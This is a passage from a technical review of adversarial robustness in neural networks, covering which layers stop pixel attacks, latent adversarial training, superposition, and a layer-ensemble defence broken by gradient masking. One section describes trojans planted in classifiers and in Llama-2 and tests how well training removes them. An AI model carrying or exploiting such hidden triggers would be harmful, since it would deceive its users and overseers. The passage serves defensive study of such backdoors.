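Results from 17 other robust classifiers on RobustBench are stronger evidence because these classifiers were not used to make the images. On average, they matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, and the best matched them 73.2% of the time. Pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a classifier agreed with a person.

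The gap of 14 percentage points may be larger than it would be on other images. The search was for pictures on which robust classifiers, rather than people, disagree. The 17 classifiers are similar in design and training to the four used in the search, although Reznik and colleagues left out direct relatives of those four. As in the experiment by Feather and colleagues, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not reliably agree more closely with people.

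This is consistent with the evidence that robust networks are more human-like than ordinary ones, because Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks. Robust networks could be closer to human vision than ordinary ones and still be far from it. The kind of image also matters. Gaziv and colleagues stayed fairly close to photographs, while BigGAN can produce pictures far from any training image. Adversarial training on small pixel changes does not directly teach a network where the boundaries between categories should be that far from its training images. The norm may matter as well, since Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained under L2 limits, while all four networks used for the 2026 images were trained under L-infinity limits.

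Networks that learn what the images of each class look like, instead of only how to label them, may come closer to human judgement. Golan and colleagues found that such networks predicted people's answers better than networks trained only to assign labels, including adversarially trained ones. Those tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Reznik and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the advantage holds for ImageNet.

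## Which layers stop small pixel changes

Adversarial training on small pixel changes makes a classifier much better at resisting altered textures, but it gave little or no protection when Dunn and colleagues changed the coarser features of generated pictures. A classifier's early layers, those nearest the input, respond to edges, colours and textures, and its later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. The difference in protection may arise because the early layers remove small pixel changes before they reach the later layers.

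The argument has four steps:

1. An attack under a pixel limit enters the network as thousands of tiny changes.
2. The early layers can learn to suppress these changes before they add up to a feature of another class.
3. The later layers then receive almost the same numbers for an attacked image as for the original, so training does not push them to become robust.
4. High robust accuracy under the pixel limit therefore reveals little about attacks that change textures, shapes or objects.

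*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as one possible reading of its measurements, that imperceptible changes may easily exploit the early layers, while later layers can safely represent more. The rest of the argument is an inference from separate experiments. The evidence is much stronger for the role of the early layers than for the claim that later layers stay unprotected.

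### Threshold filters in the MNIST network

The clearest case is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images with ε at 0.3, which kept about 89% accuracy under their strongest attack. It is small enough to inspect weight by weight. The first layer has 32 filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. After adversarial training, the network used only three of the 32, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter like that only rescales the brightness of one pixel. Together with the constant and the ReLU that follow, it computes

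ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel value and α and β are constants. The output is zero for dark pixels and starts to rise once αx exceeds β. The first layer therefore produces three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. A second network, trained from different random starting weights, learned filters of the same kind. A network with ordinary training did not.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5:

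| Pixel | Original value | Output | Value under attack | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| Ink | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The filter completely removes the attack on the background. Ink still gets through, although the attacker can weaken it. A later layer can remove that variation too by subtracting one threshold from another. For example,

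ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)

is 0 for every pixel value up to 0.3 and 0.4 for every value from 0.7 upwards. (These constants are invented.) If an image were pure black and white, this would cancel every attack with ε up to 0.3. All the layers after it would receive exactly the same numbers with or without the attack, and would need no robustness of their own.

A defence like this is likely to fail abruptly. At an ε of 0.35, an attacker can raise a background pixel to 0.35, which sends a signal of 0.05 through the invented filter. Most of the 784 pixels are background, so the attacker can send hundreds of these signals at once to layers that were not trained on them. This would explain why the real network suddenly loses accuracy just beyond 0.3.

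The thresholds also explain why PGD made the network look robust under an L2 limit. PGD could not find adversarial examples even at an L2 size of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels white. Changes of about that size can make people misread the digit, so the network was very unlikely to be that robust. A background pixel below the threshold has a slope of zero, so PGD has no slope to follow toward a larger change that would get through. An attack that uses only the predicted labels avoids this problem, and even under that attack the network was more robust than one with ordinary training.

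Adversarial training also changed the later layers of this network. The second layer had fewer important weights than usual, with a wider range of values. In the last layer, the constants added to the class scores differed widely between classes, and both robust networks had a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues think that attacks can push images into or out of some digit classes more easily than others, and that the network therefore learned to be more cautious about predicting certain classes.

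They also built these modifications into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image. This suggests that first-layer thresholds are not enough unless the other weights fit them, although a better choice of constants might have worked.

*First Line of Defense* revives the idea of a designed first layer. The layer has more filters than usual, each with a large grid of weights, and an operation that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The paper reports that networks with this layer are competitive with adversarially trained ones, without any adversarial training. Many defences with similar claims failed under attacks designed for them, so this one needs to be tested against attacks designed for it.

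### Why photographs offer no easy threshold

MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a threshold between the two can remove small changes. Photographs contain every brightness in between. Suppose a first layer rounded each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph to the nearest multiple of 32 levels. A value of 30 would become 32, and would still do so after any change of up to 8 levels. But a value of 15 would become 0, and raising it by 2 levels would make it round to 32 instead. About half of all possible values lie within 8 levels of such a boundary. For those pixels, rounding would turn a change of at most 8 levels into one of 32.

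A network for photographs also needs to detect small differences in brightness. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) cites earlier work showing that the first layers of ImageNet networks form similar filters for different tasks. These filters mainly detect patches of colour and edges or stripes at particular angles. Fur and grass may differ by only a few brightness levels where they meet, so a filter that ignores changes that small will miss the edge. A filter can average over many pixels to cancel random noise, but an attacker can choose changes that match the filter's pattern, so that they add up.

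Early layers can therefore suppress some pixel changes in photographs, but they can't remove them all without losing useful detail. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls more gradually beyond the training limit and clean accuracy drops more.

### Retraining blocks of a network

Researchers can study a large network's defence by replacing some of its layers and testing the result, though they can't identify the defence by reading the weights. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) used two ResNets and two VGGs, an older design that stacks layers without the shortcuts of a ResNet. They divided each network into six blocks and trained the whole network on either ordinary or PGD images. They then chose a cut between blocks, reset all the blocks on one side of it to random weights, and retrained them on the other type of image while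 keeping the rest fixed.

The networks tested on CIFAR-10 were robust only if their early blocks had been adversarially trained. Retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. Adversarially training only the late blocks did not make a network robust.

Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the cut one layer at a time through a ResNet-18. The first layer made the largest difference, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. They then tried every combination of blocks, in case a mix of early and late ones worked better. Median robust accuracy was lower for combinations that left out adversarial training of the first blocks.

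The later blocks mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, than on CIFAR-10, whose images have lower resolution. On ImageNet itself, the second, third and fourth blocks after the first layer also had a large effect, and the earliest blocks alone were not enough. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger images need more of the network because objects cover more pixels, and that the early blocks contain too few of the weights. They trained the ImageNet network with a single-step attack instead of seven-step PGD, so some of the difference may come from the training method.

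The conclusion that retraining the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" is therefore too strong. It fits the CIFAR-10 results fairly well, but in the paper's ImageNet results, retraining the early layers is not sufficient unless "early" includes the middle of the network. The tests used 200 steps of PGD from one starting point, which is enough to compare blocks but could miss gradient masking.

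Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the hidden activations for attacked and unaltered images, using maps that place similar activations close together. In an undefended ResNet-50, the two groups already differed after the first of four blocks and barely overlapped after the fourth. The attack had produced late activations that unaltered images rarely cause, rather than ones resembling those of an unaltered image from another class.

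In an adversarially trained network, the two groups overlapped closely at every depth. Attacks still succeeded on many images, so Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that successful attacks probably turn normal-looking activations for one class into normal-looking activations for another. Such activations carry no obvious sign of an attack into later layers. This matches the finding that strong attacks on robust networks sometimes make an image visibly resemble the wrong class.

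### The order of training matters

A similar experiment gives exact figures and shows that the early-layer argument is incomplete. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) trained a ResNet and a VGG on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They split each network after each layer in turn, and for each split they tried fixing the later layers while retraining the early ones, and the reverse.

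The first layer had a very large effect on robust accuracy. Full adversarial training gave the ResNet 48.4% robust accuracy under PGD. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained only its first layer of filters on ordinary images, robust accuracy fell to 13.4%. Retraining the same layer on attacked images kept it at 46.8%, so resetting the weights did not cause the drop.

The table gives robust accuracy for two cuts in the ResNet, which has four main stages after its first layer. One cut comes right after the first stage, and the other comes right before the last stage.

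| Early layers | Later layers | Retrained last | Cut after first stage | Cut before last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Ordinary | Early | 13.6% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | Later | 1.4% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | Early | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | Later | 43.1% | did not learn |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Early | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Later | 47.5% | 45.1% |

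The 45.8% result is the best evidence that late layers do not need adversarial training. Bakiskan and colleagues took the last stage, which holds about three quarters of the network's weights, from ordinary training. They kept it fixed and trained everything before it on attacked images. The resulting network was almost as robust as one adversarially trained throughout, but its clean accuracy was 78.6% instead of 84.0%.

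Adversarial training of the very first layers is not strictly necessary, however. In the network with the 43.1% result, the first layer and first stage came from ordinary training, and the later layers learned to compensate. Their ability to do this is limited. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze more than about half of the ResNet's layers after ordinary training, the remaining layers could not learn from attacked images and did no better than guessing. In the VGG, this happened with only four layers of filters frozen.

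Combining ordinary early layers with adversarially trained later ones can also give opposite results, depending on which part was trained last. At the first-stage cut, robust accuracy was 43.1% when the later layers were trained last and 0.2% when the early layers were. This is probably because layers trained on attacked images learn to compensate for the weaknesses of the fixed layers around them. Training on ordinary images doesn't require this, so layers retrained that way may start using fragile features again.

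This also explains why robust early layers do not always protect the later ones. In the second row of the table, the early layers came from a fully robust network, but retraining the last stage on ordinary images reduced robust accuracy to 29.3%. Retraining could not have reduced it so much if the early layers had removed the whole perturbation, so some of it must have reached the last stage, which amplified it.

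Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that all layers contribute but early ones contribute more. They base much of this on the loss under attack, because accuracy stays near zero until a large part of the network is robust. When the layers up to the first-stage cut were robust and the rest were retrained on ordinary images, the average loss was 19.8, compared with 44.2 when all layers had ordinary training. They argue that lower confidence in a wrong answer is an improvement. But a loss of 19.8 corresponds to a probability of a few billionths for the correct label, so the difference would hardly matter to an attacker. The collapse after retraining a single early layer supports their conclusion more convincingly.

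*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reaches a related result mathematically, giving conditions under which robust early layers guarantee the robustness of the later layers and of the whole network. One condition is that the early layers are sufficiently connected with the rest, and the low accuracies in the table show that some such condition is needed. If it can be met with little computation, adversarial training could be limited to part of a network, which would reduce the total computation.

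### Following a perturbation through the network

Another way to find the layers that stop an attack is to measure how large the perturbation is after each one. Bakiskan and colleagues use a perturbation-to-signal ratio. For layer l, with output f_l(x) for image x, the ratio is

‖f_l(x) − f_l(x + δ)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where the bars stand for a norm such as L2. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 4) for the original image and (3.3, 4.4) for the attacked one. The difference has an L2 size of 0.5 and the original output has a size of 5, so the ratio is 0.1. Dividing by the size of the original output allows comparison between layers with different numbers of activations.

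The ratio is small at the input, about 0.06 if typical pixel values are around 0.5 and each moves by 8/255. Bakiskan and colleagues report that the ratio's changes from layer to layer support their conclusion about the importance of early layers, but they acknowledge that it is only an approximate measure. The effect of a change depends not only on its size but also on whether the next layer amplifies it or filters it out.

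Evidence from a different measure seems at first to contradict the early-layer argument. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, found that attacks hardly disturb the early layers, even in undefended networks. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations for the same images:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

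X and Y are tables with one row per image and one column per activation, adjusted so that each column averages zero. The bars here mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations arrange the images in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

In undefended networks, CKA between attacked and unaltered images stayed high through the early layers (up to a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets), then fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

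Cianfarani and colleagues also tracked how the layers changed over 100 epochs of training. In both ordinary and adversarial training, the early layers were close to their final state after about ten epochs. The later layers kept changing, and only they showed signs of robust overfitting. Cianfarani and colleagues infer that early layers function similarly in both kinds of network, and suggest freezing them after a few epochs to save computation.

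The activations of robust and ordinary networks had little in common when compared directly. Adversarial training therefore changes what a network represents, and the early layers may learn their part of that change quickly.

Early layers can matter for robustness even though attacks barely change their activations. CKA measures the overall arrangement of many images, and a small perturbation can leave that arrangement intact while containing the pattern that later layers amplify. In an undefended network, the early layers pass on a small change in a harmful form, and the change grows mostly in later layers. This would explain why replacing one early layer can destroy a network's robustness.

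### Why blame is hard to assign to one layer

Wang and Cullina (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* why measures for individual layers are hard to interpret. They start from an earlier method by Bhagoji and colleagues, which treats the first few layers as a feature extractor and measures how little an attacker must change two images to make the extractor's outputs identical. If a cat picture and a dog picture can produce the same output after tiny changes, no later layer can tell them apart, so every classifier built on that extractor is vulnerable.

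Under this method, only layers that lose information count as less than perfectly robust. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 makes every perturbation 1,000 times larger, but the next layer can undo this by dividing by 1,000. Later layers can likewise undo the effect of any layer that gives different outputs for different inputs. All such layers therefore count as perfectly robust, however badly they arrange the information for the layers that follow.

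This method reveals little about the early layers of image networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the first stage of a typical ResNet outputs 64 values at each of 1,024 positions, or 65,536. Because the early layers have more outputs than inputs, they can keep all the information in the image, and the method attributes the whole failure to later layers that reduce the number of values. Wang and Cullina therefore mix the outputs at random into a smaller set of numbers before applying the test. A layer then does well only if its output remains useful after this simple reduction, without a later layer specially designed to repair it.

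The random reduction gives information about early layers that the original method can't, but it measures only how easily a simple classifier could use their features. The trained later layers of a real network may use them much better or worse. The two orders of training gave opposite results, which shows how much those later layers matter.

### Superposition

Some researchers trace adversarial examples to the way a layer stores information. In this account, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and an image has the feature to the extent that its activations point that way. A layer with 100 activations can hold 100 features at right angles to one another, so that none affects the others. It can hold many more if the directions are only nearly at right angles, but then the features overlap. Storing more features than the layer has activations in this way is called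 superposition.

When features overlap, the presence of one makes others appear slightly present too. This interference does little harm if few features occur in any one image, and the network can learn to ignore weak signals. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05. Each adds only 0.005 to the target's apparent strength, but together they add 0.5. The weighted-sum explanation of FGSM uses the same arithmetic, and the attacker can exploit this effect at every layer.

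Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations, then try to recover them. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that a small perturbation can easily overwhelm. Adversarially trained networks kept the 30 strong features and dropped the 70 weak ones. This resembles the suppression of fine detail in the early-layer argument, but the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, which made the two groups easy to separate. The toy networks also have no sequence of layers to compare.

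In real networks, researchers estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Gorton and Lewis counted how many features were active in each part of a ResNet-18:

| Part of the network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
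| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

FGSM activated more extra features than PGD in the first layer, but almost none in the last stage. PGD's effect grew with depth and nearly tripled the count by the end. A strong attack is therefore one whose changes keep growing in later layers, even if it disturbs the early layers less than a weaker attack does. This fits the CKA results.

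Bereska and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the number of features in each layer. They did not simply count features, because many appear only rarely. They computed each feature's share p of the total activation and defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give an F of 4. If one of the four has 97% and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of activations in the layer.

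In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers, and increased it to as much as four times in the deep layers. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared and the reduction in the early layers weakened.

This is the pattern the early-layer argument predicts. The early layers discard features that small pixel changes can exploit, so the later layers receive a cleaner signal and don't need to discard features too. If superposition makes a layer easier to attack, the deep layers might become more vulnerable to changes made directly to their activations. Bereska and colleagues did not test that, and they offer their explanation only as a possibility.

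Their other results cast doubt on a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training increased the number of features in wide networks with easy tasks, such as telling two digits apart, but reduced it in narrow networks with ten classes. Gorton and Lewis, by contrast, found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 attacks. The two groups used different images and indirect measures, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the real features.

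### Whether the later layers stay unprotected

Early layers are important for resisting small pixel changes, but adversarial training may also protect the later layers. The network with 45.8% robust accuracy shows that a classifier can do well under the pixel limit even if its last stage was never trained on attacked images, but Bakiskan and colleagues deliberately built it that way. Standard adversarial training adjusts every layer on attacked images, and some of the perturbation reaches the later ones.

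The later layers do learn something useful from adversarial training. In a fully robust ResNet, retraining the last stage on attacked images gave 45.1% robust accuracy, compared with 29.3% when it was retrained on ordinary images. Given those early layers, adversarial training in the last stage therefore added about 16 points. The unequal constants in the last layer of the MNIST network are another sign that adversarial training affects a network's final layers.

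The later layers may still learn only a narrow kind of robustness. They learn to resist the part of a pixel perturbation that gets through the early layers, which in a robust network is small and limited in form. An attacker who changes an object's shape or the scene behind it can produce quite different activations, which adversarial training on pixels doesn't directly prepare the later layers to handle. The experiments that retrained layers can't show how serious this gap is because they all attacked the pixels. Measuring it requires changing the hidden activations directly.

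## Attacking and training the hidden layers directly

To test the later layers on their own, an experimenter can skip the early ones and change the hidden activations directly. Split a network after some layer into two parts: f turns an image into hidden activations, and g turns those activations into class scores. Adversarial training under the pixel limit then has the objective

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y) ]

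Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation after f instead of before it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

PGD works as before, but follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Each attack step also takes less compute because it only passes through g.

Perturbations to a classifier's hidden layers simulate changes that an attacker, or an unusual image, might cause indirectly, because someone who sends the classifier a picture can't edit its activations.

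### Choosing a hidden perturbation

A limit of 8/255 means the same thing for every pixel value because all pixel values share the same range, but activations can have very different ranges. If one activation varies between 0 and 0.1 and another between 0 and 50, a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker erase the first and hardly affects the second. With a fixed limit, the network can also easily reduce the effect of a hidden perturbation of a given size without changing any labels, because f can enlarge its outputs and g can scale them back down.

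The experimenter must also choose a layer, and the best choice has varied widely between experiments.

More fundamentally, some changes to hidden activations match no possible image. Suppose a layer computes two activations from one pixel value x between 0 and 1: ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5). The second is above zero only when the first is above 0.5, so an attacker who sets them to 0.2 and 0.1 creates a state that no pixel value can produce. Real layers have many states that no image can produce, especially where a layer has more outputs than the image has values.

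If the permitted changes to a hidden layer include every change that a pixel attack can cause there, a network that withstands them all also withstands the pixel attack. But the activations that make a network fail may never occur.

### Fragile layers in pixel-trained networks

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on the hidden layers of networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. For each layer, they measured the largest change that a pixel attack caused in any activation, averaged it over the test images, and set the attack's limit in proportion to that average. Accuracy was lower under these attacks than under pixel attacks on every dataset. It generally fell as the attack moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

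This limit allows larger changes overall than a pixel attack produces. A pixel attack may change one activation by 0.5 and most others by 0.01, but a hidden attack with a limit of 0.5 can change all of them by 0.5. Some loss of accuracy is therefore unsurprising.

In a second measurement, Kumari and colleagues added random noise at each layer, rather than searching for the worst hidden change, and measured how much the output changed relative to the noise. The adversarially trained network as a whole was less sensitive than an ordinary one, but its later layers alone were not consistently less sensitive. This fits the early-layer argument. If the early layers shrink a change to a tenth of its size, the later ones can magnify it fivefold and the output still changes by only half as much as the input.

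They then fine-tuned the networks for one to five epochs on a weighted sum of two losses, one under an attack on the pixels and one under an attack on a hidden layer. The table compares this with further PGD training and with adding random noise to the hidden layer. It shows robust accuracy under 100-step PGD on the pixels, with the best layer chosen for each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones.

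| Dataset | More PGD training | Random hidden noise | Hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 87.27% to 87.80%. On Restricted ImageNet it fell by two points.

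Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network scored 49.12%, almost four points less than under PGD. This was still five points above the 44.04% of the 2017 PGD-trained network, so most of the gain remained under the stronger attack. But the gain may not have required perturbing the hidden layers. In the same re-test, another network with ordinary PGD training scored 49.25%, and one whose PGD training stopped early to avoid robust overfitting scored 53.42%. The networks differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but better training on pixels alone can evidently raise robust accuracy by as much.

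### Hidden perturbations in fast training

Perturbing hidden layers can also make single-step training more reliable. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, started from FGSM. The backward pass that computes the slopes for the pixels also computes them for every hidden layer, so a program can perturb several layers with almost no extra computation. Park and Lee showed that this acts like a penalty on steep slopes at those layers, which keeps the loss closer to a straight line and so helps prevent catastrophic overfitting.

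They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 at the pixels and at each chosen hidden layer.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 minutes |
| FGSM with hidden perturbations | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 minutes |
| GradAlign | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 minutes |

Robust accuracy depended on which layers Park and Lee perturbed. The 44.62% came from perturbing the pixels, the output of the first layer and the output of the first of the network's three main groups of layers. Robust accuracy was zero, as with plain FGSM, when they perturbed the pixels and the outputs of the two later groups, and 43.58% when they perturbed all of these. Hidden perturbations therefore helped against pixel attacks when they were in the early layers, where much of the defence was also found in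 other experiments.

### Using hidden layers to strengthen a pixel attack

If small pixel changes could trigger the weaknesses in later layers, an attacker who aimed at those layers should do much better than PGD. Kumari and colleagues tested this with an attack that first finds a harmful change to the activations, then searches for a permitted pixel change that reproduces it. The attack reduced accuracy to 90.78% on MNIST, compared with 92.52% for PGD, and to 22.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.01%. On CIFAR-10 it was no better than PGD. The best layer to aim at was always the first or second.

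A stronger version came from Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*. They keep the network fixed and train a small classifier on the activations after each block of layers. PGD then changes the pixels, within the usual limit of 8/255, to raise the loss on a mixture of two sets of scores:

(1 − β) × final scores + β × scores from one hidden layer

The attack divides each set of scores by the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score for a wrong class, so that neither set dominates because of its scale. It tries several values of β. Once the hidden classifier gives a wrong label, the attack uses only the final scores. In most networks, the second-to-last block was the most useful target.

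This attack beat AutoAttack on all the networks tested, but usually by very little. On most networks with adversarial training, it lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. For example, TRADES went from 53.08% to 52.94%. The attack gained more on some defences that had already done badly under AutoAttack, lowering one from 13.42% to 11.09%. In an ablation across 14 defences, the hidden scores contributed more than the attack's other improvements, but AutoAttack had already largely broken several of those defences.

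Yu and colleagues also trained two networks with seven-step PGD, one of which was trained to classify attacked images from its hidden layers as well as its output. This raised clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53% and accuracy under their attack from 41.05% to 41.26%. The second gain is only 0.2 points between two single training runs and could easily be chance, though they present it as evidence that robust hidden features improve the whole network.

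Both attacks could use information from any layer, but neither found many errors that the best pixel attacks had missed. This is strong evidence that pixel changes within the limit can't produce most of the fragile hidden states.

### Training against failures not known in advance

Attackers who don't stay within the pixel limit may still be able to produce the fragile states. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether training with perturbations to hidden activations protects against failures developers haven't anticipated. The idea is that a small change to later activations might imitate a large, unfamiliar change to the picture.

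They compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on the input, and with training that adds random noise to the hidden layers, using both images and text. In each experiment they planted eight trojans, which are hidden associations that make a network misbehave when a certain trigger appears. They then fine-tuned the network on data without the triggers and tested it on clean data, unfamiliar attacks and the trojans.

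The image experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Four trojans were triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. Fine-tuning lasted one epoch. The 18 unfamiliar attacks came from a later version of the benchmark by Kang and colleagues and did not include FGSM or PGD.

Each method produced many networks, with different limits and training times. Casper and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy and looked for the frontier, the networks that no other network beat on both. All the networks on the frontier came from latent adversarial training. Measured by the area under the frontier, latent training's improvement was 68% larger than pixel training's for both the 18 attacks and patch trojans, and 1.5% larger for natural-feature trojans.

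The 68% advantage against unfamiliar attacks is partly due to a weak baseline, because pixel training made most of the networks less robust to these attacks. By contrast, moderate L-infinity training tripled the score on unseen attacks in 2019 tests by Kang and colleagues. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, since some of their own runs improved too. But they fine-tuned for only one epoch, and the comparison might look different against a network trained for longer.

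They also perturbed the last activations before the network averages over positions and computes the class scores. The scores are weighted sums of these activations, so a perturbation of a given size can narrow the gap between two classes' scores by the same amount for every image. Training against these perturbations therefore mostly means widening the gap, which has to happen in the earlier layers. The gains came more from changing what reaches the final layer than from making a series of later layers robust.

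### Results for language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, but a language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can be. Casper and colleagues used perturbations to the embeddings as the input-level baseline and compared them with perturbations a few layers deeper.

The first text experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The unfamiliar attacks were passages people had written to fool such a classifier. Perturbing the third layer improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did for these attacks, and by 1.0% more for trojans. The advantage appeared mainly in models that balanced clean and robust performance. At the extremes, some of the best models came from the other methods.

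The second used Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot model with 32 layers. Casper and colleagues trained it on a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable text, then on acceptable text alone while perturbing either the embeddings or the fourth layer. They then measured how well it had forgotten the unacceptable text. They did this with two datasets, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons and BeaverTails.

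| Dataset | Forgetting unacceptable text | Forgetting trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no clear difference | hidden layer better |
| BeaverTails | hidden layer better | embeddings better |

The trojans were the same in both cases, so the training text alone reversed the result. Under some settings, all three methods strengthened a trojan in the model. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training.

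An embedding is already an internal state of the model, so these experiments compare two depths more than they compare inputs with hidden layers. When the researchers tried each layer of the text classifier, most early layers worked fairly well and the third worked best. They chose the third layer partly by its score on the attacks that were supposed to be unfamiliar. A developer who doesn't know which failures to expect could not choose a layer this way. The researchers report that latent adversarial training is less predictable than input-level adversarial training and takes more effort to configure.

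### Combining predictions from several layers

Another approach leaves the hidden layers unchanged and uses the disagreements between them. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer of an ordinary ResNet-152, then attacked the network's final output on CIFAR-10 images within a limit of 8/255. The final label changed, but most of the intermediate classifiers were still correct. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers.

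Attacks on other layers were similarly local. An attack on an early layer had little effect on the middle and late layers, and an attack on a middle layer had little effect on the early or late ones. Yu and colleagues, however, had found that attacking the 17th layer of an ordinary WideResNet disrupted all the later layers and changed the final label.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this disagreement. The network receives four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Classifiers at several layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest adjusted score from all the adjusted scores for that class. It then uses, for example, the second- or third-highest result for each class as that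 class's final score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has badly fooled the last of three layers:

| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Late | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.7 | | |
| Second-highest | | | 0 | −2 |

An average would give "car", because one layer is very confident. CrossMax gives "dog", because two layers agree.

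Without adversarial training, a combination of three such networks scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Light adversarial training raised these scores to about 78% and 51%, both above the best results on RobustBench at the time. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images. An attack on the defence also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, as with many robust networks.

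### How the defence failed

The robustness was mostly gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the released code, plotted the loss around an image, and found it full of spikes, mainly because of the random changes to the input. To test the original attack, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

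In their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, ran PGD on that version and used the resulting images against the real defence. CrossMax bases its answer on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, and these can change with every step. Averaging lets the attacker target all the layers at once. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images as they added each improvement.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
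|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
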